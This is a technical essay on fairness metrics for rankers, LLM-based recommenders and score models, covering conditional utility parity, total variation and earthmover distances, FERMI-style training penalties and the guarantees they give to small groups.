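A job site can serve men and women equally well overall but be better at finding administrative jobs for women and managerial jobs for men. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proposes a criterion that detects this difference.

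A user's utility is the exposure of the items the user wants, divided by the most exposure those items could have. Suppose a user wants one managerial and one administrative job, and the site ranks them first and third. With the usual attention weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50 for the first three positions, the utility is (1 + 0.50)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.92. The managerial job contributes 0.61 and the administrative job 0.31. Utility parity requires the average utility to be the same for both groups of users. Conditional utility parity requires the average contribution from each job category to be the same for both groups.

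The contributions add up to the user's utility, so the overall gap γ is the sum of the category gaps γ_a, and

|γ| ≤ Σ |γ_a|, summed over the categories a.

Parity in every category therefore guarantees overall parity, but the reverse does not hold. In the table, the absolute values of the category gaps add up to 0.20, while the overall gap is zero. The category gaps also matter when the mix of users changes, as in the same researchers' earlier paper on stability. If the site attracts more women, its overall utility stays at 0.70, but its average utility for managerial jobs falls.

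Limiting the total variation distance between groups' exposure distributions does not limit utility gaps. If a site shows everyone the same action film, which 80% of men and 40% of women want to see, the exposure distance is zero but the utility gap is 0.40. If it shows each group different films and everyone gets exactly what they want, the exposure distance is 1 but the overall utility gap is zero. Limiting utility gaps in advance would require comparing the groups' joint distributions of recommendation lists and interests. Utility depends only on those two and lies between 0 and 1, so the overall gap and each category gap are at most the total variation distance between the joint distributions.

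### Mixing rankers to close the gaps

Taturyan and colleagues train several ranking models, for example with more weight on women's data or on men's. They then assign each model a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to draw one model at random whenever it makes a list. The mixture's utility is the average of the models' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If one model has a gap of +0.06 in managerial jobs and another a gap of −0.03, using them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 gives a gap of zero. But if every model favours men for managerial jobs, no mixture can remove the gap.

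The method chooses the probabilities that maximise overall utility while keeping each category's average utility close to a target over a range of possible shares of women. The target, usually a percentage of the utility an ordinary ranker achieves, prevents the method from reaching parity by serving both groups badly. Unlike in the earlier paper on classifiers, the solution is exact, because utility is linear in the probabilities.

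A test of the method simulated a job platform with 8,000 users and 300 jobs. Men and women had the same interests, but the training data omitted some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative jobs. Requiring only overall parity had no effect because the gaps in the two job categories cancelled out, so the method picked the ranker with the highest estimated utility. When the share of women rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary ranker's overall utility stayed the same, while its utility for managerial and administrative jobs moved by about 20% in opposite directions.

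Requiring parity in each category brought the gaps close to zero, but only by making the rankings more random, which lowered utility for both groups. When the targets were at least 90% of the ordinary ranker's utility, the method could not close the gaps and kept a single ranker. With these models, there was no better way to equalise the groups.

The results were better on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. There, the pool of 19 rankers included some that gave extra weight to one gender's favourites in a genre. The data covered 5,018 users, 28% of them women, and six genres. With targets at 90%, the method narrowed the gender gap in every genre and changed each genre's utility by less than 10%. An earlier method, ITFR, changed utility by amounts ranging from −21% for science fiction to +51% for horror, and it widened the gender gap for horror.

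Another earlier method, CatFAIR, compares each genre's share of men's and women's lists without considering which films the users want. It closed the gap in romance by halving women's utility in that genre, which shows that equalising exposure can hurt the group it is supposed to help.

On MovieLens, the method could meet a target of keeping every genre at 100% of the ordinary ranker's utility in only six of ten random splits of the data. As with the earlier method, the guarantees do not cover changes in what women or men want.

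### Audits of language models

A language model can recommend items directly from a written request, which may mention the user's gender, age or nationality. To measure how such a mention changes the recommendations, auditors usually send one prompt that names a group and one that does not, then compare the two lists. *PerFairX* (2025) and many other studies use Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

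This has a simple relation to total variation. If two lists of k items have m in common, their Jaccard similarity is J = m/(2k − m). If each list is treated as a distribution that gives every item on it probability 1/k, the total variation distance is d = 1 − m/k, the fraction of the list that differs. Therefore

d = (1 − J)/(1 + J).

A similarity of 0.50 means that a third of the items differ, not half.

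Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, tested models that knew nothing about the user except the attribute in the prompt. The models chose 20 items from a list of 500 colleges, songs or films, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. *HALF* (2025) reports similarities for larger commercial models in two settings, called recency and top-rated. The last column of this table applies the formula to the average similarities, so it is approximate:

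| Study | Model | Recommendations | Jaccard similarity | Share of the list that differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Colleges | 0.45 | 38% |
| Andre and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Songs | 0.73 | 16% |
| Andre and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Colleges | 0.50 | 33% |
| Andre and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Songs | 0.54 | 30% |
| *HALF* | DeepSeek-V3 | Top-rated | 0.340 | 49% |
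| *HALF* | o4-mini | Recency | 0.231 | 62% |

These differences are large, but mentioning a group in the prompt may not cause all of them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different lists. Suppose a model picks 20 songs at random from the same 40, whatever the prompt. Two lists will share ten songs on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.33, even though the underlying distributions are identical. Llama 3.2 sometimes repeated the same song several times, and Andre and colleagues think this instability inflated its differences. Refusals have a similar effect because, as *HALF* points out, they produce empty lists, which overlap with nothing.

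The auditor should send each prompt many times, pool the lists for each prompt and compare the pooled distributions. Comparing two batches of lists from the neutral prompt in the same way shows how much of the distance is due to chance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) sets out a protocol of repeated queries for a related problem, measuring how consistently models recommend brands. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) reduces the noise by using the same random numbers, user history and instructions for both prompts. Some noise probably remains, because one changed word early in a list can alter everything after it.

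### What a neutral prompt cannot show

Comparing each group's list with the list from a neutral prompt doesn't show how similar the groups' lists are to each other. Suppose the lists for men and for women each share ten of their 20 items with the neutral list. The two lists could be identical, if both replaced the same ten items with the same new ones, or have nothing in common, if the men's list kept the first half of the neutral list, the women's kept the second half, and their new items all differed. In both cases, each list has a similarity of 0.33 to the neutral list.

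Many studies summarise fairness as the range or variation of these similarities across groups, and both are zero in this example even when men and women see completely different items. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) also notes that the prompts that produced the highest similarity were not necessarily the fairest, because one group's list could still be closer to the neutral list than another's. To assess differences between men's and women's lists, an auditor should measure the distance between them directly.

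Models may also make assumptions about users when given the neutral prompt. Andre and colleagues found that the models recommended mostly Western films to users of unstated nationality, much as they did to users described as Western. This measure therefore makes the lists for Western users appear unbiased and those for everyone else appear biased.

Recommendations can also differ between groups when the prompt never mentions group membership, because other information reveals it. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) reports this for people who write posts rather than for users. Three language models selected ten posts from pools of 100, in 90 experimental conditions with 100 trials each. Given only the text, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented those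 aged 25 to 34 by 2.7 points. When the models also had engagement data such as likes, telling them who the authors were changed little. An audit that only added or removed this author information would have missed most of the skew. A user's viewing history can probably reveal gender or age in a similar way.

Recommendations that change with a user's sensitive attributes are not necessarily worse. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* compared four language models with and without these attributes in the prompt. Adding the attributes raised the score of the worst-served group for all four models and reduced the relative variation between groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, this variation fell from 0.577 to 0.416, and the share of users who received at least one relevant item rose from 36.3% to 37.1%. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened for the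 other three models, so whether the attributes seem to help depends on the metric.

### If groups want different items

Equal exposure is the wrong goal if groups want different things. Andre and colleagues acknowledge that a model which appears unbiased because it gives everyone the same list may have failed to personalise it. In experiments by Amigó and colleagues on Netflix ratings, showing everybody the most popular films produced no dependence between user groups and the films shown. The most accurate real system produced some dependence, but scored higher for placing useful films near the top (1.605, compared with 1.296 for the popularity list).

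The usual reply is to account for relevance, as equal opportunity accounts for qualifications. The auditor then checks whether women and men who want managerial jobs find them equally easily. Holistic AI's library includes ratios of precision and recall between groups for this purpose, and *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* measures utility gaps separately from list overlap.

Conditional utility parity is only partly consistent with this advice. It counts only items that users want, but it averages each category over all users, including those with no interest in it. In the MovieLens data, romance makes up 40% of the films that women want and 28% of those that men want. Even a perfect ranker would have a romance gap of about 0.12, and closing it would mean serving women's interests less well or showing men more romance than they want. Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic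 parity applies here too.

Taturyan and colleagues describe a variant closer to equal opportunity. For each category, it includes only the users who want something in it and divides their utility by the best achievable for that category alone. The category gaps no longer add up to the overall gap, so parity in every category does not guarantee overall parity. An auditor therefore has to check the overall gap separately.

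Conditioning on relevance also requires reliable data about what people want. Platforms mostly infer this from clicks and applications, but users can't click on jobs they never saw. Taturyan and colleagues could measure the gaps correctly in the simulated job platform because they knew the users' true interests. A real platform with the same flaw in its records would underestimate women's interest in managerial jobs, and could report equal utility even though many women never saw the managerial jobs they wanted. The platform could reduce this problem by showing some users a random selection of jobs and recording which ones they choose, but those users would get worse recommendations in the meantime.

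## Scores whose cut-off is not yet fixed

An average can hide a disparity in scores, as it can in recommendations, because gaps can cancel out. A lender or school often receives a score between 0 and 1 for each applicant and chooses the cut-off later. Colleges may adjust theirs every year as the numbers of places and applicants change. An auditor who tests the score before the cut-off is set does not know which selection rates to compare. The outcome is therefore the score itself, and a group's selection distribution is the distribution of its members' scores.

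### Equal averages, unequal selection

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but their selection rates depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
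| Above 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from A and half of B. At 0.4 the advantage reverses.

All three distances detect the problem. The total variation distance is 1, because the groups have no score in common. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.5, the largest gap in the table. The earthmover distance is 0.3, because everyone in A has the same score and every member of B is 0.3 away from it.

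Checking parity at one cut-off is common but not enough, because groups with equal selection rates at that cut-off can have different rates at another. *The more the merrier* (2025), on credit scoring, checks only one. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example in which two people from one group score 0.35 and 0.55, and two from another score 0.45 and 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 selects one person from each group. A cut-off of 0.6 selects one person from the second group and nobody from the first, which is a gap of 50 percentage points (the paper gives 67).

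Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when scores can take infinitely many values, equal selection rates at a finite number of cut-offs do not guarantee equal score distributions. The rates must be equal at every cut-off. An auditor can still come close by testing a fine grid of cut-offs. If the gap is at most ε at each tested cut-off, and at most a share s of either group scores between two neighbouring ones, then the gap at any cut-off is at most ε + s. For example, if 20 cut-offs leave at most 5% of each group in each interval, the gap at an untested cut-off can exceed the largest tested gap by at most 5 percentage points.

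### The area between two curves

Han and colleagues propose two metrics that cover the whole distribution. The first, ∫ |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| dx, is the area between the groups' density curves, which show how common each score is. Han and colleagues call this area total variation, but it is twice the total variation distance as defined here, so it runs from 0 to 2.

The second metric is the area between the cumulative curves. Let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of each group that score t or less. A cut-off at t selects 1 − F_A(t) of group A and 1 − F_B(t) of group B, so the gap in selection rates is |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|. If every cut-off from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average gap is

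∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt,

which is the area between the cumulative curves.

This area is also the earthmover distance. Moving probability from score x to score y carries it across every cut-off between them, a range of length |x − y|. The total movement is therefore the amount that crosses each cut-off, added up over all cut-offs. At least |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| must cross the cut-off at t, because one group has that much more probability below it. Matching people at the same percentile never sends probability across a cut-off in both directions, so exactly this amount crosses each cut-off. In the example, the gap is 0.5 over a range of cut-offs of length 0.6, so the distance is 0.3.

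Without the absolute value, the same integral gives the difference between the groups' average scores. In the example, this difference is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0. The gap in average scores equals the earthmover distance only when one group's selection rate is at least as high as the other's at every cut-off.

The average over cut-offs can differ from the gap at the cut-offs a lender actually uses. If a lender's cut-off is always between 0.5 and 0.8, the gap is always 0.5, not the average of 0.3. The metric also depends on which numbers the vendor uses as scores. If the vendor replaces 0.2 with 0.45 and 0.8 with 0.55, the applicants stay in the same order, but the earthmover distance drops to 0.05. One solution is to replace each score with its percentile in the whole applicant pool. If there are few ties, the metric then averages the gap over the different shares of applicants that the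 lender might accept.

The cumulative metric is also easier to estimate from a sample of N people. Its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the density metric's shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/N^0.8.

### What the 2023 re-tests found

Han and colleagues used both metrics to re-test two established ways of reducing bias. One adds a penalty for the gap in average scores during training. The other trains an adversary to guess each person's group from the score. These are the results for gender on US census data about employment, averaged over ten runs, with the density metric halved to give total variation:

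| Training | Accuracy | Gap in average score | Selection gap at 0.5 | Earthmover | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| Penalty on averages | 81.6% | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Adversary | 77.7% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The penalty reduced the gap in averages by 94% but the earthmover distance by only about half. On the Adult income dataset, it reduced the gender gap in average scores from 0.26 to 0.01, but selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5 still differed by 16 percentage points.

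The adversary had the lowest earth mover's distance in all eight of Han and colleagues' comparisons, but it lost more accuracy. They concluded that researchers had underestimated the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity. They based this conclusion on two methods, neither of which directly minimised a distance between the distributions.

Total variation can also exaggerate a disparity. When a model was trained on Adult with the adversary, the average scores of men and women differed by less than 0.01, and their selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5 differed by 0.3 percentage points. Yet the total variation distance was 0.44, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training, and it varied widely between runs. The model had probably given almost everyone a similar score, so tiny shifts in score were enough to separate the groups.

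### Distances that are easy to train with

A developer can also penalise a distance between the groups' score distributions during training. Rychener and colleagues point out that the usual distances all imply the same definition of perfect parity, since each is zero only if the distributions are identical. But some are much easier for a computer to minimise than others.

Rychener and colleagues prove that a distance computed from a sample is, on average, never below the true distance and usually above it. This causes difficulty when a model is trained in small batches. For example, if men's and women's scores are both uniform between 0 and 1, the true distance is zero, but the scores of one man and one woman will differ by 1/3 on average. A model trained on small batches therefore partly learns to reduce sampling noise.

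They avoid this by squaring the gap at each cut-off instead of taking its absolute value. The resulting area can be written with average differences between pairs of people:

∫ (F_A(t) − F_B(t))² dt = average |a − b| − ½ average |a − a′| − ½ average |b − b′|.

Here a and a′ are the scores of two random members of group A, and b and b′ are those of two random members of B. In the opening example, the distance is 0.3 − 0 − 0.15 = 0.15. The usual sample estimate also pairs each person with themselves. These pairs have a difference of zero, so they make the averages within groups too small and the distance too large. Leaving them out removes the bias, if every batch contains at least two people from each group.

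In a test on simulated data, the uncorrected method with batches of four stopped improving after about 500 examples, when its loss was still relatively high. With batches of 50, it learned slowly but was still improving after 4,000 examples. The corrected method learned quickly and reached a low loss with batches of four.

Rychener and colleagues also compared the new method with an older penalty based on an approximate earthmover distance. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether US defendants reoffend, the two methods offered almost the same trade-off between accuracy and Kolmogorov distance (0.661 and 0.666 on a summary measure where higher is better). Training took 10 seconds with the new method and 2,299 seconds with the earthmover penalty.

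For scores between 0 and 1, the earthmover distance is at most the square root of the squared-gap area, so when the penalty is small, the average selection gap is small too. The Kolmogorov distance can still be large, because a large gap over a very narrow range of scores adds little area. The developer should check that distance separately after training.

### Moving scores until the distributions match

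A developer who already has a model can adjust its scores instead. To achieve exact parity with the least squared error, the developer replaces each person's score with a weighted average of the scores at that person's percentile in each group. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* generalises this rule by letting the user choose how large a distance may remain between the groups' score distributions.

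For two groups, the added squared error has a simple formula. Let Δ*(u) be the original gap between the groups' scores at percentile u, Δ(u) the gap after adjustment, and r₁ and r₂ the groups' shares of the population. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, the adjustment adds

r₁r₂ × average of (Δ*(u) − Δ(u))².

The best way to reduce the gaps depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the average gap (the earthmover distance), the best adjustment subtracts the same amount from every gap, stopping at zero. If it applies to the root-mean-square gap, every gap is multiplied by the same factor. If it applies to the largest gap, only the gaps that exceed the limit are reduced.

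Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. The lower half of the men score 0.50 and the upper half 0.90, while the women score 0.40 and 0.60:

| Limit | Lower half (men, women) | Upper half (men, women) | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0 |
| Average gap of 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.0025 |
| Root-mean-square gap of 0.1 | 0.47, 0.43 | 0.82, 0.68 | 0.0038 |
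| Largest gap of 0.1 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.0050 |
| No gap | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.0125 |

Halving the earthmover distance from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces accuracy by only a fifth as much as removing it. But in every row except the last, some cut-off still produces a selection gap of 50 percentage points. For instance, when the largest score gap is limited to 0.1, a cut-off of 0.45 selects all the men and half of the women. Limiting the largest score gap to ε guarantees only that the selection gap at a cut-off is no larger than the share of a group that scores within ε of that cut-off. A lender concerned about selection rates should limit the Kolmogorov distance directly.

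Another way to preserve accuracy is to enforce parity only where the cut-off is likely to be. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require identical distributions above a chosen score and leave the rest mostly alone. This suits a hospital that monitors only its highest-risk patients, or an agency that allocates subsidised housing to the top of a list. In the example, equalising only the upper half gives the men and women in that half a score of 0.75 and adds an error of 0.0113. This saves little accuracy because most of the original gap was at the top. The protection also disappears if the agency later lowers its cut-off below the chosen score.

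These adjustments use each person's group at the time of prediction, which limits where they are legal. Since 1991, for example, Title VII has prohibited US employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

### When equal distributions are the wrong goal

Adjusting scores by percentile works badly if a model gives every member of one group the same score. In the opening example, if the groups are of equal size, exact parity would give half of each group a score of 0.35 and the other half 0.65. But everyone in group A starts with the same score, so a lottery would have to determine which of them get 0.65.

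Rychener and colleagues describe a realistic version in which an employer sets salaries by predicted skill. Younger candidates' skill matches their college grades, while older candidates' skill depends on work experience, which the employer hasn't recorded. Skill has the same distribution in both groups. The most accurate model gives each younger candidate a score equal to their grades and every older candidate a score of 0.5. Exact parity makes older candidates' scores depend on their grades too, although these reveal nothing about their skill. Rychener and colleagues consider this less fair than treating all older candidates alike. But without parity, an employer who hires candidates scoring above 0.6 would take 40% of the younger ones and none of the older ones. The better solution is to collect data on experience.

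In other cases, if the recorded outcomes are biased, parity can improve accuracy even though measured accuracy falls. In another of the paper's examples, the best model for the recorded outcomes has an error rate of 35%, and exact parity raises it to 40%. Measured against the true outcomes, which nobody recorded, parity lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%.

Equal distributions can also hide unfairness within part of a group, such as people over 60. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, show that every model with equal score distributions implicitly pairs members of one group with members of the other who receive the same score but may have little else in common. Their method first pairs people with similar characteristics, then trains the model to give both members of each pair similar scores. For any pairing, the average score difference within pairs is an upper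 limit on the earthmover distance. Kim and colleagues accept that this method may not give the best trade-off between accuracy and parity.

Exact parity also makes a score uncalibrated when the groups' base rates differ. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay their loans. The average calibrated score in a group equals its base rate, so the earthmover distance between two groups is at least the difference between their base rates. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other repay, the distance for a calibrated score is at least 0.30. An auditor who accepts this difference can instead compare people from each group who had the same outcome. *RECAST* (2026) uses the earthmover distance to compare both whole groups and group members with the same outcome.

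### Parity among people with the same legitimate factors

Conditional demographic parity requires equal distributions among people who share a factor that the decision may legitimately use. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* illustrates it with loans:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
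| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The lender approves men and women at the same overall rate, so every distance between their selection distributions is zero. Yet at each income level, it approves women 20 percentage points less often than men.

Closing the gaps between men's and women's approval rates at each income level can create an overall gap. If the lender approved women at the same rate as men with the same income, 70% of women and 50% of men would get loans. Approval would then depend only on income and chance, so the overall gap could be no larger than the total variation distance between the men's and women's income distributions, which is 0.50 here.

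To measure conditional disparity in scores, the paper computes an earthmover distance between groups at each level of the conditioning variable, then combines the distances. The result depends on how the levels are weighted. For example, if there are three income levels and the only gap is 0.40 among high earners, who make up 5% of applicants, weighting the levels equally gives 0.13, while weighting them by number of applicants gives 0.02.

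One way to achieve conditional parity is to use only the legitimate factors as inputs. In tests on four datasets, this removed the disparity but made predictions much less accurate. Training a separate model for each level is impractical when some levels have few people. The paper's methods instead train one model on all the data, with a penalty on the conditional distances. They generally lost less accuracy than the alternatives for the same degree of conditional parity. Penalising the ordinary earthmover distance also reduced conditional disparities in the two tests with numerical predictions, but the prediction errors were larger.

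*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), on demographic targets for generative models, points out that the choice of legitimate factors needs a justification from outside the mathematics, such as law or knowledge of the field. It also cites warnings that the chosen factors can perpetuate past unfairness. If women earn less because of discrimination, a lender that conditions on income treats the resulting difference in approvals as acceptable.

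## Training a model to keep group distributions close

A developer who adds a fairness penalty to the training loss usually has to calculate it from small batches of people, because memory limits how much data a large model can process at once. Small batches make a distance between score distributions noisy, and they can hide a gap in decisions completely. A batch of one person, for example, contains only one group and so never shows a gap. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, developed a method called FERMI that works with batches of any size. It minimises

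training loss + λD,

where D measures how strongly outcomes depend on group, and the developer chooses the weight λ.

### The penalty

The penalty D is called exponential Rényi mutual information. Let p(o, a) be the share of all people who belong to group a and receive outcome o, p(o) the share who receive outcome o, and π_a the share who belong to group a. Then

D = Σ p(o, a)² / (p(o)π_a) − 1, summed over all outcomes and groups.

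If outcome and group were independent, p(o, a) would equal p(o)π_a. Some algebra turns the definition into a sum of squared departures from independence:

D = Σ (p(o, a) − p(o)π_a)² / (p(o)π_a).

D is the chi-square divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one expected under independence. It equals the chi-squared test statistic divided by the number of people, and it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. For equal opportunity, the developer calculates D among qualified people only. For equalized odds, the developer averages the values of D for qualified and unqualified people, weighted by their numbers.

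D is also a weighted average over groups. If p_a(o) is the probability of outcome o in group a, then

D = Σ π_a χ²_a, where χ²_a = Σ (p_a(o) − p(o))² / p(o).

On the job site with four job types and equal numbers of men and women, D is 0.049. If women are only 10% of users, D falls to 0.023, although the site treats them exactly as before.

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the formula simplifies to π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂)² / (r(1 − r)), where r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates, r is the overall rate and π is one group's share. With groups of equal size, selection rates of 60% and 50% give D = 0.010, while 2% and 1% give only 0.0017. The second pair fails the four-fifths rule because 1% is half of 2%, so a low D does not ensure that a model meets the rule.

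### What a small penalty guarantees

Lowy and colleagues prove a series of lemmas by which D limits other measures of unfairness:

- The mutual information between outcome and group is at most ln(1 + D), which is at most D.
- The sum of all the gaps |p(o, a) − p(o)π_a| is at most √D. Each of these gaps includes the group's share as a factor, as in the subgroup fairness metric that Foulds and colleagues criticise, so a small group's gap always looks small.
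- The gap between a group's probability of an outcome and the population's is at most √D divided by the smallest group's share. The same holds for equal opportunity, with shares measured among the qualified.

Another lemma concerns Rényi correlation, the highest correlation obtainable by assigning numbers to the outcomes and to the groups. The lemma as printed is wrong to give D as the upper limit of this correlation, and as its exact value when there are two groups. The correct limit is √D. For example, if two groups of equal size have selection rates of 60% and 40%, the correlation is 0.2 but D is 0.04. The formulas in *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) are consistent with √D, since the correlation is one singular value of a matrix and the penalty is a sum of squared singular values. A penalty of 0.01 therefore allows a correlation of 0.1.

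### Weaker protection for small groups

The limit that divides √D by the smallest group's share is looser than it needs to be. A better one starts from a group's total variation distance from the population, which is half of Σ |p_a(o) − p(o)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ |p_a(o) − p(o)| = Σ √p(o) × |p_a(o) − p(o)| / √p(o) ≤ √χ²_a,

because the probabilities p(o) add up to 1. Since D is the sum of π_aχ²_a over all groups and no term is negative, χ²_a is at most D/π_a. Therefore

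total variation distance from the population ≤ ½√(D/π_a).

The table gives both limits for D = 0.01. The last column assumes that the group is the smallest one.

| Group's share of the population | Limit on distance from the population | Limit from the published lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 10 |

The published limit is useless for groups that make up 10% of applicants or less, because it is at least 1 and no distance can exceed 1. The better limit still allows much lower selection rates for small groups. At D = 0.01, a model that selects half of all applicants could select 28% of a group that makes up 5% of them, and 51% of everyone else. If the two groups were the same size, the selection rates could be no further apart than 45% and 55%. A model that selects half of everyone else could even reject every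 member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, which gives D = 0.0099.

To give a 5% group the protection that a 50% group has at D = 0.01, the developer would have to reduce D to 0.001. The developer could instead weight all groups equally in the penalty, but this makes the estimate noisier because it depends more on the few people in small groups.

For two groups, the distance between their selection distributions is at most ½√(D/(π(1 − π))). This bound is smaller by a factor of √2 than the one obtained by bounding mutual information by D and then applying Pinsker's inequality.

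### Training with small batches

D is hard to estimate from a small batch because it contains squares and quotients of probabilities. Lowy and colleagues avoid this by writing each term as a maximum:

p(o, a)² / (p(o)π_a) = the largest value of 2w p(o, a)/√π_a − w²p(o), over all numbers w.

For a fixed w, the right-hand side is linear in p(o, a) and p(o). Both probabilities are averages over people, so a random batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of the expression. The group shares π_a don't depend on the model, so the method calculates them once from the full dataset.

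Training then alternates between adjusting the model to reduce the loss and the penalty, and adjusting the numbers w to bring the expression closer to its maximum. Lowy and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, this converges for any batch size to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer help. D may still be large there, because λ only sets the weight of the penalty, so a developer who uses FERMI has to measure D after training before relying on any of the limits above. The 2026 classifier method of Taturyan and colleagues instead sets a limit on its fairness measure directly.

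A more serious problem arises if the system later applies a cut-off. The formula treats outcomes as random draws from the model's predicted probabilities, so for a yes-or-no decision, a group's selection rate is its average predicted probability. If these averages are equal across groups, D is zero, even if a cut-off would select the groups at very different rates. The guarantees hold for a lender that approves people at random with the predicted probabilities, but one that uses a cut-off needs to recalculate D from its actual decisions.

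### Experiments with FERMI

Lowy and colleagues first trained logistic regression models on the Adult income dataset, with gender as the group. FERMI gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than all competing training methods, for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It did so even when every method used the whole dataset at each step, so small batches cannot be the only reason for its advantage. Lowy and colleagues leave the full explanation to future work.

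FERMI's advantage was larger with small batches. With batches of one, the rival methods could not beat a naive baseline that randomly replaces predictions with the most common answer. With batches of four, FERMI performed nearly as well as it did on the full dataset. It also performed well when the researchers randomly deleted 90% of the gender labels, which left about 3,000 people with a label. Real labels may not be missing at random, for instance if people who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race.

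Other tests used more complex models and more groups:

- A neural network flagged toxic comments, and the researchers compared its false positive rates for comments about Christians with those for comments about Muslims and Jews. With batches of 128, FERMI was about as good as a rival called MinDiff. With batches of 16, it was better.
- On the Communities and Crime dataset, the researchers used up to 18 yes-or-no attributes, which define 262,144 possible groups. FERMI made fewer errors than its rivals at the same level of unfairness, especially with many attributes.
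- In a test unrelated to people, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose colours gave away the answer, and the researchers treated colour as the group. Without a penalty, the network misread about 80% of black-and-white test digits. With FERMI it misread about 30%.

The result with 18 attributes gives little information about how the model treats each group. At D = 0.01, the limit on a group's distance from the population reaches 1 when the group's share is 0.25%, and the average share of the 262,144 groups is far smaller.

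### Other divergences and changing populations

In *f-FERM*, Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023) extend the method to other f-divergences, including Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation. They again write the penalty as a maximum over extra variables and prove convergence for every batch size, though the guaranteed convergence is generally slower than for the chi-square version.

Total variation limits selection gaps directly, but as a penalty it protects small groups less well than D does. The penalty is half the sum of |p(o, a) − p(o)π_a| over all outcomes and groups. For each outcome, the differences p(o, a) − p(o)π_a add up to zero across groups, so the other groups together contribute at least as much to the sum as any one group does. If the penalty is τ, a group's distance from the population is therefore at most τ/(2π_a). This limit is ten times as large for a 5% group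 as for a 50% group, while the limit from D is only about three times as large.

In tests on Adult with gender as the only attribute, the choice of divergence made little difference. It mattered more with four groups defined by race and gender and batches of eight, where a light Kullback–Leibler penalty improved both accuracy and parity. No divergence was best in every experiment, and Baharlouei and colleagues suggest choosing one by cross-validation. The model in these tests always picked the outcome with the highest predicted probability, so the limits on D do not strictly apply to its decisions.

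These methods also account for populations that change after training. Taturyan and colleagues assume that only the mix of groups changes. The robust versions of f-FERM instead penalise the worst case among all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data, and Dr. FERMI does the same for the original penalty. Baharlouei and colleagues trained models to a parity gap of 0.02 on income data from California or Texas, then tested them on data from 50 states. A version designed for large changes kept the gap smallest, while one for small changes was more accurate. Both had better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than earlier methods.

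### Newer penalties

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the groups' whole score distributions, which avoids FERMI's reliance on average scores. Their penalty is

−ln[ (Σ p(o)q(o))² / (Σ p(o)² × Σ q(o)²) ],

with integrals instead of sums for continuous scores. Here p and q are the distributions of the two groups, and the penalty is zero only if they are equal. These are the results for gender on Adult, averaged over ten runs:

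| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equal-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (internal representations) | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

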